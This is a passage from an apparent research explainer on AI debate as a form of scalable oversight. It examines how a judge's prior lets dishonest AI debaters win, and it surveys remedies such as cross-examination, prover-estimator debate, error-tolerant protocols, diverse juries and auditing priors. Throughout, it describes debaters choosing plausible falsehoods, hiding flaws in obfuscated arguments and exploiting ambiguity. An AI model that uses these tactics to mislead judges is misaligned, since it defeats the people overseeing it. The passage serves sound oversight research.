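The quantities in brackets depend on how many acts of each kind people would give up if punishment became slightly more likely. The prior no longer appears because the rule depends on how people respond to it, not on how common each kind of act already is. If the threat of punishment discouraged no harmless acts, the court would need only a likelihood ratio above 1, which amounts to scoring whether the evidence raises or lowers its belief.

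Someone who has to act on a debate's answer needs the judge's final odds, which include the prior. A developer training debaters cares about what the reward will encourage, and could base it on how much the debate changed the odds. If the judge states the odds before and after the debate, both can use the same verdict, and nobody has to choose a single rule for handling the prior.

However, Kaplow's result does not justify rewarding the story about the rigged lottery. The prior that drops out of Kaplow's formula is a base rate, the share of harmful acts among all acts. Everything known about the particular case counts as evidence. A judge's plausibility prior can reflect both how often debaters defend falsehoods and how absurd this answer is, and only the first of these drops out.

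Kaplow also points out that a rule based on the final odds can undermine itself. If a court demands stronger evidence, people become less afraid to do harmless things that might look suspicious. More cases involving harmless acts then reach the court, which may lower the probability that a defendant is guilty at the new threshold.

Posner gives an example of the same problem. A bus hits someone on a road where company A runs 51% of the buses and company B runs 49%, and there is no other evidence. If courts always hold A liable, A will take great care and B will have little reason to. Eventually B will cause more than half of the accidents, and the statistic that justified the rule will point to the company less likely to be at fault. In the same way, a judge who always favours the plausible answer gives the debater defending it no reason to make sure it is true.

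### Whether judges can follow the instruction

Telling a judge to start from even odds assumes that people can choose what to believe. Laudan (2013), in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, doubts that jurors can. Laudan interprets the presumption of innocence as an instruction about what counts as proof, which a juror can follow while suspecting that the defendant is guilty.

Experiments suggest that such instructions have some effect but leave part of the prior in place. *Jurors' Presumption of Innocence* (Scurich and John, 2017) found that people thought a suspect more likely to be guilty once prosecutors had filed charges than when the suspect had only been named. An instruction to presume innocence reduced their belief in guilt. But participants' beliefs before the evidence still helped predict their verdicts, even after the researchers controlled for participants' final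 beliefs. If debate judges behave similarly, a prior could influence the verdict beyond its effect on the final probability. Calculating the winner from the judge's stated probabilities would avoid this extra influence.

People may also change what they report without changing what they believe. In one experiment, 275 people eligible for jury service gave significantly higher estimates of a defendant's innocence when asked about legal innocence than when asked about factual innocence. A debate judge who reports 50% after being told to start at 50% may likewise be repeating the instruction rather than reporting a belief.

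Jurors also have trouble ignoring specific information. Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies of evidence that a judge had ruled inadmissible. Telling jurors to disregard the evidence did not reliably remove its effect on their verdicts. Jurors seemed more likely to comply when the judge explained why the evidence should not count. This suggests that instructions to debate judges should explain why their first impression may be unreliable, for example because a debater may have chosen a falsehood to match it.

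Giving people something specific to do seems to help more than telling them to be unbiased. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) repeated the earlier death penalty experiment with new instructions. Participants told to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, were as biased as those who received no such instruction. Others had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. This largely removed the difference in how the two sides rated the studies.

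The instruction to "consider the opposite" suits a debate judge because it targets how the judge evaluates each argument and doesn't change the prior. The judge could ask whether a quotation would seem equally convincing if it supported the other answer. However, the experiment measured whether people treated the two studies evenly, and they could have done that while giving either one the wrong weight.

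In a second experiment, about first impressions of personality, Lord and colleagues found that materials that drew attention to the opposite possibility also worked better than asking people to be fair. An opponent in a debate may have a similar effect. For example, participants in a study by Recchia and colleagues relied less on an AI's answer after reading arguments for both sides.

Changing an AI judge's procedure also seems to work better than telling it to be careful. Zhou's judge, for example, accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer first than when it was told to reject anything doubtful. However, that judge could solve most of the problems alone, and the experiment had no opponent. Elasky and colleagues did use a weaker judge and an opponent, and in their experiments a simpler prompt roughly halved the benefit of debate for one pair of models. The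 results of an experiment that tries only one prompt may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the judge.

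## Which protocol changes reduce the prior's influence

Instructions help only if the judge follows them. A developer can also change the rules of the debate so that the verdict depends less on the judge's first impression.

### Who picks the answers and who goes first

A dishonest debater benefits most from the judge's prior when it can pick its own falsehood, so one remedy is to take that choice away. The developer could draw two answers at random from a model that has never trained against this judge and give one to each debater. In the illustration with ten falsehoods, this would raise the accuracy of a judge who went by plausibility from 32% to 76%.

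Random drawing can leave the judge with no true answer to pick. If the model is right 30% of the time, two independent draws will both be wrong 49% of the time. The method also assumes that the model's mistakes are not unusually plausible. This is doubtful for a model trained on human approval, because that training favours mistakes people accept. The debaters also still choose their own arguments, so they can search for plausible falsehoods to use in them.

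Another option is to debate a single answer, as Elasky and colleagues did, so that nobody picks a second answer to tempt the judge. Kenton and colleagues used a similar format for training. In one prompt, they told the judge to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it, because the solver might cite nonexistent results. The single-answer format depends on a critic that can expose the solver's plausible mistakes.

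A judge can also have a prior about the debaters, like the judge in Demski's example who learned to distrust whoever answered second. If the first answer is right nine times out of ten, a judge who knows the order starts at 9:1 against the second. The developer can hide the order by shuffling the debaters' labels before the judge sees the answers. A debater might then claim to have answered first, but so could its opponent. Hiding the order removes real information, so the judge will make more mistakes when the debate is inconclusive. But the debater who answered second can then win with modest evidence, so it has a reason to provide some.

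The order of the arguments matters too. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the OpenAI team's rules for its physics debates. Both debaters wrote at the same time, so that neither gained an advantage by speaking first or last. Both also had to make a case of their own, because honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack the other side's account. Carro and colleagues made a second copy of each debate with the order of the arguments swapped. This shows when order decided the verdict, though it does not make any one judge less sensitive to order. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first in both copies, the developer can discard both verdicts.

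Drawing the two answers at random and showing them in a random order does not change how believable they are. A judge may still find the true one absurd.

### Smaller claims and cross-examination

If the judge cannot assess an answer fairly, the debaters can argue about something smaller. Under the OpenAI team's rules, a debate went as follows:

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four short claims.
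2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument.
4. If the debaters challenge any objections, a new round begins about one of them.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its depth limit, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

The team had not decided who should choose the objection for the next round. To make the test hard, they let the dishonest debater choose.

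The puzzle about the floating ice cube with an air bubble inside shows how this can help. When the ice melts, the water level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. A judge may feel sure that the level must fall, since the bubble takes up space. After two rounds, the debaters may be arguing only about whether the air is heavy enough to matter. The judge's intuition about the water level is irrelevant to that question, and most people know that air is light.

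But judges also have priors about small claims. Suppose a correct argument contains twenty of them, and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. If the errors are independent, the judge has a 64% chance of rejecting at least one. A dishonest debater who can find such a claim and steer the debate to it will win.

The judge's prior on the original answer can also regain influence when the judge evaluates the structure of the argument. Barnes and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often divided a problem in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true, so checking the claims one by one does not reveal the flaw. The rules let the honest debater object to the structure instead, but the judge then has to decide whether the claims support the answer, and belief bias distorts that judgment.

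Smaller claims introduced ambiguity. A debater had only 250 characters to state ideas unfamiliar to the judge, and a dishonest debater could later choose whichever meaning suited it. For example, if it said that the bubble adds to "the amount of ice", it could mean volume when that sounded right and switch to weight when its opponent objected.

The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which the honest debater questions a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot tell which meaning of the claim will be useful later. If it says "volume" and the opponent later says "weight", the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. In theory, this greatly enlarges the class of questions that debate can settle. It also lets the judge instead assess whether two statements conflict, which requires no opinion about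 which answer is plausible.

Cross-examination relies on honest debaters being consistent. The rules allowed a debater to ask the same question about ten times and show the judge only the most useful reply. If an honest copy gives a careless reply 5% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one careless reply about 40% of the time. A dishonest copy that contradicts itself half the time will almost certainly do so within ten attempts. One contradiction then has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5 in favor of dishonesty, unless the judge also learns how many attempts it took.

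### Prover-estimator debate

Recursion and cross-examination don't deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for this problem. One AI, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true.

The estimator begins by giving a probability for the prover's claim. Each round then has four steps:

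1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the claim. If the new figure differs from the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover earns the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
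4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the next round is about that.

In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim. The prover gains or loses the difference between the estimator's probability and the human's answer, and the estimator loses or gains the same amount.

Suppose a true claim holds if two independent subclaims both hold, and the estimator wrongly gives it a probability of 30%. The prover says this is too low. The table shows two ways the estimator could continue. It omits a small reward from the start of the game. The first difference counts half as much as the last one.

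| Estimate for each subclaim | Implied probability of the claim | Prover's gain from the change | Prover's gain when the human confirms a subclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0.60 × ½ = 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 55% | 30% | 0 | 0.45 |

An estimator that corrects itself is penalized for being inconsistent, but if it doesn't correct itself, it is penalized when the human answers. Later rounds are weighted more heavily so that an honest prover's final gain is larger than any earlier losses.

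Suppose the claim is false because one of its ten subclaims is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% probability. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it will gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, even though the estimator hasn't found the flaw.

This works as long as small errors in the estimates cannot add up to a large error about the claim. Under this condition, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call ρ-stability, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. In the earlier example of published papers, ρ is 4 when two thirds of them support the claim, and 50 when only 50 out of 99 do. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10.

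An honest prover with a stable argument earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the depth of the argument. A prover that often gives wrong answers earns less on average, provided the estimator has somewhat more computing power. For a ρ of 4 and a depth of 5, developers would need on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates to get a useful training signal. With ten subclaims at each step, picking subclaims at random would require about 100,000 debates. But the proven bound on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with each subclaim added to a step, so the guarantee is practical only for arguments that split into a few subclaims at each step.

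The original proof defined stability incorrectly. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and joined as authors of the July 2026 version.

This protocol doesn't ask the judge how plausible the original answer seems. Instead, the estimator must state a prior and loses reward if that prior is wrong, a stricter penalty for error than most human judges face. However, the protocol treats the human's answer in the last round as the truth, so if people wrongly reject a small claim, the estimator is rewarded for predicting their mistake.

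This protocol, like the later rule by Li and colleagues, rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical steps with machine-checked proofs and keep the protocol for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### An attempt to train it

Training may not produce the ideal players that a guarantee assumes. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY. Both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human and judged the final claims by majority vote. The estimator trained after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to those verdicts, and the prover trained after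 every fifth batch.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In one transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

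Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives do not translate into something ordinary training can learn. They consider this a structural problem, not just a matter of scale. Their experiment cannot establish that, because by their own account it was also limited by small models, shallow debates and unreliable verdicts. They also changed how the estimator is rewarded. In the original protocol, it gains whatever the prover loses, but they trained it directly on the other models' verdicts.

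The experiment did not test obfuscated arguments, and its prover changed too little to show whether a capable one would exploit the estimator. The experiment does show that prover-estimator debate needs models that can already divide a claim sensibly and estimate probabilities. Li and colleagues expect their later protocol to be easier to train, because each side's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, so the estimator has to keep adapting.

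### Letting the critic overrule the judge

All these protocols treat the human's answer to a small enough question as correct. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) drops that assumption and allows the human to be wrong on an unknown subset of questions, up to a fraction ε of them.

Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions in advance. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob can replace the human's answer with any other. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would hold even if the human's answers to any such fraction of questions were wrong.

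Suppose ε is 1% and there are a million equally likely questions, so Bob can overrule 10,000 answers. Alice claims that most of 100,000 records point one way, and which way each record points is one of the questions. If 70,000 support her claim, she still wins after Bob overrules 10,000 of them, but if only 55,000 do, he can overturn the majority. Bob can also defeat any argument that depends on twenty particular judgments, because he can overrule all twenty.

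Bob cannot list every question to mark, so Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. To find out whether a question is marked, anyone can ask Cliff and then reset it to the saved state. Testing Cliff on random questions shows whether it marks too many. However, Cliff has to anticipate the debate, and Irving did not know how to avoid this.

The protocol prevents Alice from winning with a falsehood that people happen to believe, because Bob can overrule them. It does not help her establish a truth that people happen to reject, because Bob has no reason to correct their mistake and Alice has no power to. Unless she has another argument that avoids the misconception, she loses, just as she would have before.

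Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, asked in a comment how anyone would choose ε. Many of the questions that people would have to answer have no ground truth, so no experiment can measure how often their answers are wrong. Irving replied that a larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers, which allows a rough estimate if the distribution of questions is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it a little, though Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

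Raising ε in this way finds the largest value at which the system is still useful, which may be smaller than the value needed to protect against judge errors. If judges are wrong on 3% of questions but the system stops doing useful work when ε reaches 2%, it will run with too little protection, and its performance won't reveal this. Developers can detect the problem by comparing the judges' answers with those of a larger team, but only on questions where more effort leads to better answers. The comparison would miss any misconception that the larger team shares with the judges.

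Wei Dai also doubted that many arguments would remain after Bob made his marks. He argued that the questions that bear on any one topic are usually a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob could mark every one of them. Irving's reply did not address this point. Dai's objection seems right for narrow disputes, such as whether one airline flew supersonic aircraft, but less of a problem for claims that rest on evidence from many places.

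*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) replaces the single ε with two error rates, for a setting in which a person checks one model's answer. The first is how often a check would pass a false claim even if the person did it properly. The second is how often the person does the check incorrectly. The second is easier to measure, because researchers can give people checks with known results. Researchers would still have to measure both rates on the kind of claims that trained debaters make.

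### Several judges with different priors

Judges may differ in which falsehoods they find plausible. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues describe this proposal and add that it leaves open how to weigh jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to mix humans with AIs.

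The mathematical case for juries is Condorcet's theorem. In the version given in *The doctrinal paradox* (2018), the accuracy of a majority vote rises towards 100% as the jury grows, provided that jurors decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. A majority of seven independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time reaches the correct verdict 87% of the time.

Jurors who share a misconception do not err independently. Suppose all seven jurors are wrong on the same fifth of questions and each is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each juror is right 70% of the time overall, but their majority is right only 79.5% of the time, and adding more such jurors can never raise that above 80%. A debater who can steer the debate towards the questions they all get wrong will win almost every debate there.

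Diversity helps because fewer jurors share the same mistake. If only two of the seven jurors have any given misconception, and the other five are each right 87.5% of the time, the majority is right on 88% of the questions it affects. The dishonest debater has to find a falsehood that appeals to at least four people with different beliefs. Such falsehoods exist, because some misconceptions are nearly universal, but there should be fewer of them.

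Adding copies of one model does not provide this protection. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, panels of identical AI judges kept the majority's error, as Voudouris, Witte and Akata had predicted. Developers could count how often judges make the same mistakes, then choose accurate judges whose mistakes rarely overlap.

### Auditing the prior

A developer can also correct the judge's prior without changing the debate's rules. This requires records of past debates in which someone later established the correct answer. Michael and colleagues collected such records, because their judges gave probabilities and everyone saw the correct answer after the debate.

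In a hypothetical example, a developer finds 200 debates whose correct answers were later established and in which judges began at 4:1 in favour of the more plausible answer. If the judges had been calibrated, that answer would have been true about 160 times, but it was true only 110 times. The odds to use are therefore 110:90, or about 1.2:1.

In the next debate, the judge again finds one answer four times as plausible as the other, then hears evidence that favours the other answer by 3 to 1. Starting from odds of 4:1, the judge would give the less plausible answer a probability of 43% and reject it, whereas the corrected odds of 1.2:1 should lead the judge to give it 71% and accept it. Two hundred debates are enough to make this correction useful but not precise. The more plausible answer could reasonably be correct in 48% to 62% of such debates, which puts the less plausible answer's final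 probability between 65% and 76%.

The correction applies only to debates like those in the record. Judges who begin at 9:1 need a separate count, and so do subjects where people have different misconceptions. Debates that someone later resolved may also be easier than the rest, so judges' first impressions may be less reliable on unresolved debates than on the audited ones.

Correcting the starting odds does not help when a judge discounts arguments because their conclusion is implausible. The same records can help detect this. If judges multiplied the odds of the less plausible answer by 3 when they should have multiplied them by 6, their final probabilities for that answer will be too low even after the correction. Before debate is used on new kinds of questions, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, recommends also checking that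 the critic is better than the judge at classifying answers and that the judge verifies the critic's objections.

An audit measures the debaters who took part in it, so its results may not hold after retraining. Once judges start at odds of 1.2:1, plausible falsehoods win less often. Debaters may respond by switching to less familiar falsehoods with better-looking evidence, which would make the plausible answer true more often. Or they may get better at finding falsehoods that judges believe, which would make it true less often. The table shows how much the right conclusion could change even if the first impression and the 3:1 evidence stay the same.

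| Times the plausible answer was true, out of 200 | Starting odds to use | Probability of the other answer after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 160, as the judges expected | 4:1 | 43% |
| 150 | 3:1 | 50% |
| 110, the audit | 1.2:1 | 71% |
| 70 | 0.54:1 | 85% |

A judge who kept using the old audit would say 71% in every case. The developer therefore has to repeat the audit after each round of training, or stop training the debaters once the audit begins. Repeating it is easy in mathematics, where Kenton and colleagues had an answer key and could measure accuracy throughout training, but much harder on the questions debate is meant for. If answers take six months to arrive and the developer retrains the debaters every month, the newest complete audit describes debaters that are six versions old.
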